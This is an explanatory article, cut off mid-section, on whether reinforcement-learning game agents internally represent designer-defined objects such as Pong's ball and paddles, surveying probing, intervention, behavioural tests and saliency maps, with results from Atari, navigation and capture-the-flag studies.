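# Do trained game-playing agents represent the objects their designers think matter?

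## What would it mean for an agent to represent an object, and how is that tested?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations, chooses actions, and occasionally gets a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Most agents today are neural networks, and researchers have long trained agents mainly on games.

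Game designers describe a game in terms of objects such as balls, paddles, coins and goals, and they write the reward in the same terms. A network trained on the game may or may not divide it into the same objects. Only experiments can settle whether it does, and they are easy to misread because "represent" covers several claims of very different strength.

### The objects in Pong

Pong, the Atari 2600 version of table tennis, is among the simplest of these games. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and a built-in opponent moves the left-hand one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation, the agent gains points when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses points when the ball passes its own.

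The programmers had to keep track of all this in the console's 128 bytes of memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) went through annotated source code for 22 Atari games to find which byte holds which variable, in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. For Pong they list six variables: the ball's horizontal and vertical positions, the positions of the agent's and enemy's paddles, and the two scores. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes the same screen as three moving objects and two score displays, each with a category, position, size and colour. Lists like these make up a game's designer ontology: the objects, properties and relations its makers use to describe it and write its reward.

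The agent gets none of this information. By default it receives a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, or 100,800 numbers. Researchers usually shrink the image to 84 by 84, convert it to greyscale and supply the last four frames together, since a single frame cannot show which way the ball is moving. That leaves 28,224 numbers, none of which is the height of the ball. Colour alone would not distinguish all the objects either, because the enemy's paddle and the score digits are the same orange. The designers think of the reward as a fact about a ball and a paddle, but the agent receives it only as a number, which is zero on most frames.

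A learned variable is any quantity that the network's internal activity tracks between the pixels and the choice of action, whether or not people have a name for it. The question is how far the learned variables match the list of six.

### Four kinds of network

The evidence comes from networks that differ a good deal in what their training demands.

Model-free agents learn to get reward without learning to predict what the game will do next. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, in small steps. An agent's policy is the part that maps observations to actions.

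Other agents contain a world model, a network that learns to predict the next observation from past observations and actions, so that the agent can practise on the predictions. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict the symbols that follow. DIAMOND produces the next frame by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Such a network summarises the situation in a vector of internal numbers called its latent state.

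AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi only by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, and a tree search uses the network repeatedly to look ahead. The version that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines ran 800 simulated continuations per move during self-play. Sequence models learn from written game records to predict the next move, much as a language model predicts the next word, rather than to win.

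### Four things "represents" can mean

Someone who says that a trained network represents the ball's height in Pong could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

1. *Readable*: a small predictor can recover the ball's height from the network's internal activity.
2. *Decodable*: the predictor does better with the trained network's activity than suitable controls allow, for instance better than with the raw pixels or with the activity of an untrained network.
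3. *Used*: if someone alters the activity that carries the ball's height, the network's output changes as it would have changed had the ball moved.
4. *Used as the ball*: the network still relies on the ball's height when the things that went along with the ball in training no longer do.

A network can satisfy any of these and fail the next. The gap between "used" and "used as the ball" is the least obvious, and Pong shows why it exists. The computer opponent moves its paddle to meet the ball, so in ordinary play a learned variable that tracks the opponent's paddle also roughly tracks the ball. A policy based on that paddle would win games, and some Pong agents do follow it. The paddle would then be a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the intended object in training and that the agent uses in its place.

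Philosophers have run into the same problem. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) collects several accounts of what makes an internal state be about something outside the system. On one account, the state must vary reliably with the thing. This is too permissive for Pong, where the same state varies with both the ball and the enemy's paddle. On another, a state is about whatever it was selected or trained to track, but if training never separated the ball from the paddle, it is unclear which one that is. On a third, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we can say that a state represents something when saying so improves prediction across a range of conditions, including ones that did not occur. This last account at least suggests an experiment in which the ball and paddle move independently, to see which one predicts what the agent does.

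### Reading off a variable with a probe

Most of the evidence on the two weaker claims comes from probes. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a known quantity from a frozen network's internal activity.

To probe for ball height, an experimenter lets some agent play and saves tens of thousands of frames, each with the true height from the console's memory. Anand and colleagues used 35,000 frames to train each probe, 5,000 to tune it and 10,000 to test it, and made sure that no test frame also appeared in training. The experimenter then runs every frame through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activity of one layer as a vector h of perhaps 256 numbers. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant:

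ŷ = w·h + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared difference between ŷ and the true height y on the training frames, usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is essential for big layers such as AlphaZero's, which hold 16,384 numbers each. McGrath and colleagues chose one that pushes most of the weights to zero. The last step is to score the probe on frames that were not used to fit it.

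The probe is linear because a more powerful one might compute the ball's height from whatever partial information the layer contains, and the score would then reflect the probe's abilities rather than the network's.

For quantities on a scale, the usual score is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average height over the test frames. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ignores the network and always predicts ȳ scores 0. A probe that does worse than that scores below 0, which happens more often than one might expect.

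As an invented example, suppose ball height in a game has a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 pixels) and the probe's squared error averages 168. Then R² = 1 − 168/400 = 0.58. The probe is typically off by about 13 pixels (the square root of 168), whereas always guessing the average would be off by 20. Whether an error of 13 pixels is small enough to return a ball depends on how tall the paddle is, which R² alone doesn't show. It therefore helps that *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) gives probe errors in degrees, centimetres and metres per second, next to the error of a control that uses no world model.

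Where the probe has to pick a label, the common score is F1. For a given label, precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores than the ordinary average is. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 (invented numbers again), the ordinary average is 0.6 but F1 is only 0.45. Anand and colleagues treat every memory byte as a label with 256 possible values, so their probe for ball height chooses among up to 256 answers. If the ball is at 100, an answer of 101 counts as just as wrong as an answer of 10. F1 and R² can therefore look very different for the same network, and comparing them across studies as if they measured the same thing would be misleading.

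### What to compare the score with

A probe score is hard to interpret without baselines. On the 22-game benchmark that Anand and colleagues built, a dummy that always guesses the most common value has a mean F1 of 0.14. A probe on an *untrained* network, with random weights, reaches 0.44, and in the game Hero it reaches 0.75. Training the whole network on the right answers gives 0.82, which serves as a practical ceiling. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore only slightly better than the result with no training, and is weak evidence that a network has learned where things are. The untrained network probably scores well partly because even a random convolutional network (the standard type for images) roughly preserves the layout of the picture, which a probe can exploit. Its scores are much lower for small objects, averaging 0.19 across the games for balls and missiles, compared with 0.58 for scores,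 clocks and lives.

The other natural comparison is with a probe on the raw input, which can show that a high score owes little to the network. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Zhang finds that a linear probe on IRIS recovers the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9994, but a linear probe on the raw pixels does almost as well, at 0.9989. For the ball's horizontal position, the probe on IRIS gets 0.85 and the probe on the pixels gets −1.31, so IRIS does make that position easier for a linear probe to recover.

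The −1.31, though, suggests that the control probe fitted noise in its training frames, which would make it easy to beat. A probe that found nothing useful in the pixels could have predicted the average and scored about 0. Zhang's untrained network even scores −1.14 for the paddle, which can be predicted almost perfectly from the raw pixels. The ball result would probably survive a better control, since 0.85 is also far above 0, but the size of the gap adds little to the evidence.

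A further check is to shuffle the labels, so that each frame carries the ball height of some other frame, and train the probe again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, repeats the shuffle ten times and reports how much of the control's error the real probe removes:

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

In the invented example above, a shuffled probe that does no better than predicting the average has an error of 400, so the formula again gives 1 − 168/400 = 0.58. If a probe on raw pixels had an error of 300, the formula would give 1 − 168/300 = 0.44, a fairer estimate of what the network contributes.

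Shuffled labels catch leaks between training and test data, but they make a soft opponent. There is no pattern in them that could carry over to new frames, so any probe will fail on them, however powerful it is. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted a control that a powerful probe *could* pass. They worked with language, where the usual task was to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. In their control task each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can only do well by memorising the list. They define

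selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and the results were sobering. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Going by the first figure alone, the two probes are equally good. Going by the second, the more powerful one could have learned nearly anything, so its success reveals little about the network underneath. The same idea carries over to games, where Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, scramble the cells of a Hex board in a fixed way, which keeps the information and destroys the patterns that matter to a player.

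Selectivity is still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the definition and concludes from a low value only that one cannot tell what the probe exploited. It has a weak spot too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a random-label task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests pointed the opposite way. The trouble lies in the assumption that random labels cannot be in the representation. A random label attached to a word is still a function of that word, and the network does encode which word it is. (A warning about vocabulary: Zhang uses "selectivity gap" for something else, the difference in R² between a nonlinear and a linear probe.)

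### Why "the information is in there" says so little

All this fuss about controls has a mathematical reason behind it. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information, written I. The data processing inequality says that processing can never increase it. Write Y for the ball's position, X for the frames and h for the activity of some layer. The position determines what is on the screen and the layer is computed from the screen alone, so

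I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h)

No layer of a network can contain more information about the ball than the input pixels do. In that sense, every Pong agent contains the ball's position before training, and training can only preserve or lose that information.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish between how much information a layer contains and how accessible that information is. A photograph encrypted with a reversible cipher technically contains exactly as much information as before, but nobody can find the face in it. Similarly, a layer can put information into a form that a limited decoder, such as a linear probe, can extract. A probe score therefore measures how accessible a quantity is to that particular probe.

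So a failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing. In one late layer of DIAMOND, Zhang gets an R² of −0.27 for the ball in Breakout with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one. The layer contained the information, but in a form that a weighted sum could not recover. Nor does any particular score mark the point at which a variable counts as present. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this about their own chess probes, and trust sharp rises across layers or over the course of training more than any fixed threshold.

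Information that a probe can recover is also not necessarily useful to an agent. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares world models on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block into place. A linear probe recovered the state of the scene about equally well from four of the models, with R² between 0.89 and 0.90, but their success rates on the task ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. This probe therefore did not detect what made some of the models more successful than others.

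The choice of probing target may be part of the problem. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier work on probing for object positions never showed that probe scores were related to playing well. They instead probe for whether a reward occurs in a given state, and across pretraining methods those scores correlate with later performance on nine Atari games. This makes reward probing a sensible way to choose a pretraining method, but it does not help much with the question about objects, since reward could be easy to read from a network that keeps no separate record of the ball.

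### Changing the network from the inside

To find out whether a network uses a variable, the experimenter has to intervene, which means changing the network's internal activity to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

The simplest kind reuses the probe. Its weights w point in a direction in the space of activity, the direction along which predicted ball height increases. So one can add a multiple of it,

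h′ = h + αŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length one and α sets the size of the push, and let the rest of the network carry on from h′. Zhang did this to IRIS on Breakout and measured how far the predicted next symbols moved away from the original prediction. The bigger the push, the bigger the change, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions.

That conclusion seems premature. A large enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output, and a larger push will usually change it more. The claim needs a comparison with random directions of the same length or, better, a check that the *content* of the change is right. For example, a push towards "ball higher" should produce a predicted frame with a higher ball. The paper reports neither. Its results show that the output is sensitive to these directions, but not that the network treats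 them as the position of the ball.

Activation patching avoids part of this difficulty by using activity that the network itself produced. (Zhang uses the name for the pushes just described, but it more often refers to the method described here.) The experimenter runs the network on a frame with the ball near the top and stores the activity of one component. The experimenter then runs it on an otherwise identical frame with the ball near the bottom, replacing that component's activity with the stored activity. If the agent now moves its paddle up, the component carried the ball's height to the decision. Random damage would rarely produce this specific result. The method needs pairs of frames that differ only in the property being tested. If the enemy's paddle is also higher in the first frame, the patch carries both heights, and the experiment cannot show which one affected the agent's move.

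Resampling instead tests whether the network needs a component at all. The experimenter replaces the component's activity with its activity on another frame, chosen at random, so the values are realistic but unrelated to the current situation. If play gets worse, the component mattered. Setting the activity to zero is cruder and riskier, because the rest of the network may never have received that value. In a related test on IRIS, Zhang replaced symbols with zeros, averages and random entries from the vocabulary. The three methods ranked the symbols in nearly the same order, which suggests that the choice of replacement made little difference there. A null result is harder to interpret, because networks often store the same information in several places and removing one copy may change nothing.

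McGrath and colleagues raise a concern that applies to every method of this type. The altered activity may be so unlike anything the network normally produces that what follows is incoherent, in which case the experimenter learns how the network breaks rather than how it normally works.

### Changing the game instead

The alternative is a behavioural test, which changes the agent's situation and leaves the network alone. The situation is designed so that an agent that uses a certain variable will act differently from one that does not. The test relies only on the agent's actions, so it needs no access to the network's internals.

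In Pong, researchers might place the ball near the top of the screen while holding the enemy's paddle at the bottom. An agent that follows the ball will move up, while one that follows the paddle will move down. Researchers can set this up by editing the game's memory. The OCAtari software, for instance, lets a user overwrite individual bytes. Of the methods here, this one bears most directly on the strongest claim, because it breaks the correlation between ball and paddle that made the two explanations hard to tell apart. Delfosse and colleagues mention Pong agents with misaligned policies that after-the-fact explanation techniques failed to detect.

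Freeborn gives a complementary test, which varies things that should not matter, such as background or lighting, and checks that the system's answer about the target stays roughly the same. The two tests belong together because an agent that tracks the ball should respond when only the ball moves and behave as before when everything else changes.

Passing is necessary but not sufficient, as Lovering and colleagues say of their own concept tests in Hex, because the agent may get the right answer from another cue that the test's designer did not think of. Failing is also ambiguous. A screen with the ball at one end and the enemy's paddle frozen at the other may be unlike anything in training, and the agent may go wrong for that reason alone. A careful experimenter also makes changes that are just as strange but irrelevant to what is being tested, and checks that the agent copes with them.

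Sometimes the rules of a game make it impossible to test one concept by changing it alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a chess queen pinned against its king, where no legal change of position can remove the opponent's chance to capture the queen without putting the king in check. In such cases, one can only change several concepts at once and try to separate their effects afterwards.

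### Saliency maps

Before people used most of these tools on game-playing agents, they relied on saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the screen to highlight the regions that most affect the network's output. These maps seem to show what the agent is looking at.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make theirs by blurring. They take the current frame I, blur a small patch around the point (i, j) to get an altered frame I′, and compare what the policy does with each:

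S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π stands for the raw scores that the network gives to the available actions before it turns them into probabilities. If blurring a patch hardly changes those scores, the patch stays dark. Repeating this every five pixels across the whole screen gives the map. Measuring changes in the agent's estimate of future reward instead gives a second map.

Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds when they saw in the maps that, as the ball approached, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that wins every time, which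 works because this version of Pong is fully deterministic.

This explanation may be true, but the map does not establish it. The agent had a memory that carried information from earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current frame. An agent that had worked out the ball's path several frames earlier would produce the same dark patch where the ball is, even though it represented the ball. In the method's favor, the researchers also trained agents that they knew relied on the wrong cue. They did this by adding pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert's next move, and they report that the maps helped non-experts spot the problem.

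In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, rather than only saying where it was "focusing". Only three came with any further experiment.

Their deeper objection is that the blur changes pixels without changing the state of the game. A half-smeared ball corresponds to no situation that Pong could produce. They argue that testing a claim about balls or tunnels requires changing the ball or the tunnel. So they tested three popular kinds of explanation using a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter edit the state directly and then draws a normal screen from it.

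In Breakout, strong players open a tunnel through the bricks at one side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps of trained agents highlight this tunnel, and Atrey and colleagues tested whether this is because the agents have learned to aim for tunnels. When they shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, saliency at the tunnel fell if the tunnel moved left and rose if it moved right. The paddle was on the right in that frame, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and, in a separate test, mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together. Neither change reproduced the original saliency pattern at the tunnel, and they conclude that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explains the pattern. They also tested whether agents playing Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid, watch for nearby enemies, which seemed to be more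 salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, they found no meaningful relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving the enemies by hand made almost no difference.

In the third case, also from Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's own figure. When the researchers altered the displayed score in four different ways, the agent collected a different amount of reward, typically because it died early. So the agent did depend on the digits, which the designers meant only to report how the game is going. Yet the score's saliency stayed almost the same whether the change did great harm or little. Editing the game is what revealed the dependence. The saliency map was at most a hint about where to look, and Atrey and colleagues would use such maps only for that.

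## Do agents trained on reward alone encode where objects are?

Model-free agents are the hardest case for the idea that a network will learn to represent the objects its designers think matter, because they are trained without being told about objects such as balls or paddles and without having to predict the next frame. In the broadest direct test, which covers 22 Atari games, a linear probe surprisingly recovered less about the games' variables from trained agents than from networks with random weights. Results differ for agents that navigate mazes and houses, apparently because they have to remember things.

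### The Atari test

The test uses the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, a benchmark that Anand and colleagues built. For each frame, the software reads the bytes they identified in the console's working memory (RAM) and returns them as labels. There are 308 labels across all the games, from 5 in games such as Pitfall to 41 in Asteroids. Roughly 190 are screen positions of the player's figure, small objects such as balls and missiles, or larger ones such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The rest cover scores, clocks, lives, and details such as the room number in Montezuma's Revenge and whether each brick in Breakout is still there. Anand and colleagues drop any variable that barely changes, since a probe could guess it too easily.

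Most of their paper compares ways to train a network without any reward, but in an appendix they also trained a PPO agent on each game for 50 million frames. Its network turns the screen into 256 numbers, and two linear layers turn those numbers into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. They let the agent play, with some random actions mixed in for variety, and trained linear probes on the 256 numbers.

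The table gives F1 scores for six of the 22 games and the average over all 22. All columns use frames from the PPO agent's play. "Self-supervised" is the paper's method, which trains a network of the same design to recognise which frames follow one another. "Supervised" is a network trained on the right answers.

| Game | Agent's game score | Majority guess | Untrained network | Trained agent | Self-supervised | Supervised |
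|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Asteroids | 489,862 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Average of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

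Probes scored lower on the trained agent than on the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, the same in Asteroids, and higher only in Tennis. The Pong agent won 21 to 0, a perfect result, yet its probes scored 0.09.

Tennis is a strange exception. The agent was losing, and its score of 0.66 is higher than the supervised network's, which is supposed to be an upper bound. Something about the frames from that game must be unusual, so Tennis is poor evidence for or against agents encoding where objects are.

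### Agents that never found a reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture the agents scored exactly 0, and in Private Eye they scored −10. These four games can't show much about what a network learns from reward, because the agents received essentially no reward in them. They also account for more than half of the total gap between trained and untrained networks. Without them, the gap is much smaller, with averages of 0.29 for the trained agents and 0.35 for the untrained networks, though the trained agents are still behind in 16 of the remaining 18 games.

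One might expect an agent that has learned nothing to look like an untrained network. But in Montezuma's Revenge the trained agent scored 0.07 against the untrained network's 0.68, so training seems to have destroyed information. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process that could do this. They took the last hidden layer of several DQN-type agents and estimated what they call its feature rank:

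feature rank = number of singular values of Φ/√n that are larger than ε

Here Φ is a table with one row of network activity for each of n = 5,000 game states, and ε is a small threshold. Each singular value measures how strongly the activity extends along one independent direction, so the count is roughly the number of directions the network can use to tell states apart. The rank was higher in Pong, where rewards are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where they are rare. In games with rare rewards, the rank tended to fall during training, and in some agents it collapsed.

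A plausible reason is that when the reward is always zero, the correct prediction is always zero too, and a network can produce that by giving every screen nearly the same internal activity. Lyle and colleagues propose adding a penalty that keeps some of the network's outputs close to their values before training. Agents trained with this penalty score much better in Montezuma's Revenge, which fits this explanation. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports a similar collapse in PPO agents on Atari, severe enough to make the policy less able to act differently in different states. So the explanation probably also applies to the agents that Anand and colleagues probed.

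It can't explain Pong, however. An agent whose network could no longer tell one screen from another would not win 21 to 0.

### How could an agent win at Pong and score 0.09?

The scoring gives no credit for near misses, which may partly explain the low scores. It can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised and self-supervised networks scored 0.87 and 0.79 in Pong with the same kind of probe. The ball also isn't especially hard for linear probes to find, since Zhang recovers its position from world models of Pong with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98.

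But those networks show only that exact positions can be recovered from the frames. A Pong agent may not need them. It could play well with a network that recorded the ball's height only to within a few pixels, yet a probe scored on predicting the exact height could do very poorly. An R² score for the same agents would reveal this approximate information, but Anand and colleagues report only F1.

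The choice of layer may matter even more. The 256 numbers come from the layer just before the agent's output, and the output consists of weighted sums of them. In Pong there are seven sums, six that score the possible actions and one that estimates future reward. Training on reward only requires the layer to support those seven sums.

Suppose the ball is 10 pixels above the paddle. The agent should move up whether the two are near the top or the bottom of the screen, so a good last layer could encode the difference in height and drop the two heights. The probes test for the two heights, so they would give this agent a low score even though it encodes exactly what it needs to know about the ball. This is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test by probing earlier layers, or the last layer for the difference.

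The paper also gives only one number per game for the trained agents, an average over object positions, score displays and everything else. This average doesn't show which information the Pong agent lost, and losing the score display would not make it play worse.

So the result is good evidence that a linear probe cannot read the designers' variables exactly from the last layer of these PPO agents. It is much weaker evidence that the agents don't keep track of the ball. It also illustrates the problem Zhang and colleagues raised, that nobody had shown that probe scores for object positions correlate with playing well.

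### Later work on similar agents

Anand and colleagues call their result preliminary and say it needs thorough investigation with other policies and models. Later studies of DQN, PPO and Rainbow (an agent that combines DQN with several improvements) have mostly addressed other questions, though some of their findings are relevant to this one.

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a small maze, drawn as a 15 by 15 picture in which only the agent's position changes. They then froze the network up to its last hidden layer and trained a new output stage to reach a different goal. A linear output stage should have been enough if the frozen layer made the agent's position easy to read, but it never worked better than learning from scratch. A nonlinear output stage did,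 and with one type of network it did so even when the original agent had trained on reward alone. This suggests that the frozen layer still encoded the position, but not in a form that a linear readout could use, so the Atari scores should be read with care. Wang and colleagues also mention that analysing agents that played poorly gave unclear results, which is another reason to set aside the four games without reward.

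There is also some evidence against agents learning where objects are from reward alone. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson, 2020) trained Rainbow agents on Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Some agents saw only the screen, while others also got eight images marking where each type of object was. After about 9 million training steps, agents averaged 9,748 with the screen alone and 14,277 with the object images added. Agents that got only the object images did about as well, at 14,698. Just enlarging the network that processed the screen did not help.

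Finishing the igloo ends the level, so a screen with a finished igloo should have a high value. At some point in the game the background turns dark, but the igloo looks the same. Agents that saw only the screen failed to give a high value to finished igloos on the dark background, even though they had seen the igloo on a dark background in training. Agents that also had the object images did better. The screen-only agents seem to have learned something closer to "igloo on a light background" than to "igloo". However, Davidson did not probe the networks, and an agent could represent the igloo well and still misjudge its value.

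*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared how agents trained with four algorithms, including PPO and DQN, distribute their attention over labelled objects in four Atari games. Attention here means which parts of the screen affect the agent's output, not what a probe could decode from the network. None of these studies repeats the 2019 probes, so the evidence from those probes still covers only one algorithm and one layer.

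### Agents that have to remember

In most Atari games, almost everything that matters is on the screen, which helps even an untrained network do well on the probes. But an agent that has to act on something it saw or bumped into hundreds of steps ago needs a recurrent network, which passes a vector of numbers called a hidden state from each step to the next. The agent usually has to learn what to store in the hidden state.

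In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained agents on a very simple task using only reward and a recurrent version of DQN. At the start of a corridor, the agent finds out whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. It then has to walk about 50 steps before it can use this information. There are 102 possible situations (51 positions in the corridor times two places for the treasure), so a hidden state that recorded the situation perfectly would hold log₂(102) ≈ 6.67 bits of information about it. The best agent's hidden state held an estimated 6.5 bits, and no agent with fewer than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

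The researchers then added randomly drifting quantities that were unrelated to the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the hidden state held more information about the corridor and the treasure and less about the irrelevant quantities. Both trends continued long after the agent was playing perfectly. With four irrelevant quantities, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. Still, this is the clearest demonstration here that reward can make a network keep some variables and discard others. If the same thing happens in Atari, an agent will tend to lose information about a designer's variable that it doesn't need.

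Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without vision to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received only its own position and heading and the coordinates of the goal. It had no sensor for collisions. It trained with a variant of PPO, and its reward depended only on getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

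In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls. They almost always failed without memory, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

Several tests looked at what the memory contained:

- A linear probe could tell whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96%.
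- A separate network tried to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking where one can and can't walk. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area that the two cover together. It averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network led along the same paths.
- A second blind agent started the same journey with the first agent's final memory already in place. It took shortcuts, and its paths were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest possible route, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

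The second agent had its own training and would have done better than the first even with an empty memory, so the last figure doesn't isolate the effect of the trained memory. The fair comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network, and the trained memory raised efficiency by 13 points over those. It also helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, which a simple list of past moves would not obviously do.

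This test comes closer than most probing studies to showing that the information is *used*. But it was used by a second agent trained for the purpose, so the test shows that the first agent's memory contains something useful for navigation, but not exactly how the first agent uses it. The floor plans are also fairly rough, and the network that drew them could fill in some gaps from what it had learned about houses in general. Even so, the comparison with an untrained network gives the opposite result from the one in Atari, by a clear margin.

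### Capturing flags

The best-known example of an agent that picks up its designers' concepts comes from the 3D shooting game Quake III Arena. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. The maps changed from game to game. The agents saw the game from a player's point of view, as an 84 by 84 pixel image, and each played about 450,000 games. After training, they won more often than strong human players.

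The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five different moments, from shortly before the current one to shortly after, which gave 200 features. They trained a linear probe for each feature on the agent's hidden state, using 4.5 million game situations. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random case where the answer is yes above a random case where it is no, so guessing gets 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on this agent and 70% on a weaker agent trained by playing against itself.

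Some features had a dedicated neuron. For example, one neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was carrying the flag. Early in training, this information was spread over many neurons, but by around 200,000 games a single neuron encoded it.

The agents did not train on reward alone, so Jaderberg and colleagues' claim that these concepts emerged purely through reinforcement learning is a little too strong. The agents also had to predict upcoming rewards and learn how to change parts of the image, two extra tasks meant to improve what a network learns about its surroundings. The reward was also unusually informative. It drew on 13 kinds of event, including a teammate picking up the flag and an opponent returning it, so it already included the designers' concepts. The game also displays the status of the flags on the screen, so the "teammate has the flag" neuron may partly track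 an icon.

The questions are also much easier than those in the Atari test. A probe can detect whether a flag is at its base without predicting the flag's position, let alone to the nearest pixel. So the 91% and the 0.27 don't contradict each other.

### Why the results differ

Memory is probably the most important difference, but the studies differ in other ways too. The successful probes read a recurrent hidden state, which has to serve many future decisions, while the Atari probes read a layer that only has to produce the next action and an estimate of future reward. The houses and the flag maps also varied, which makes it hard for an agent to rely on a memorised routine. Memory of hidden things can't be strictly necessary, because *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to read concepts about individual squares from an agent that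 plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the whole board is visible.

A result from Wijmans and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They repeated the floor plan test on agents that also had a depth camera and found no conclusive evidence of a map, although these agents received strictly more information than the blind ones. The failed probe doesn't prove that there was no map. But an agent that can see the wall in front of it has less reason to remember where the wall is, and the researchers suspect that maps only emerge when the task has no easier solution.

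In the other experiment, a blind agent trained in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same between runs. It memorised the shortest routes instead of learning to follow walls, and reached the goal 100% of the time in that house and 0% in new ones. Pong is much more like the single house, because it has one screen and a predictable opponent.

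## Do agents act on the object itself or on something that moves with it?

An agent that plays Pong can use the opponent's paddle as a shortcut instead of tracking the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that trained agents depend on the paddle so heavily that they play no better than chance when it disappears from the screen. Later tests on 17 Atari games found large drops in score after changes that should make a game easier, though the drops don't all have the same cause.

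### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The game moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. To measure how closely the two move together, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996.

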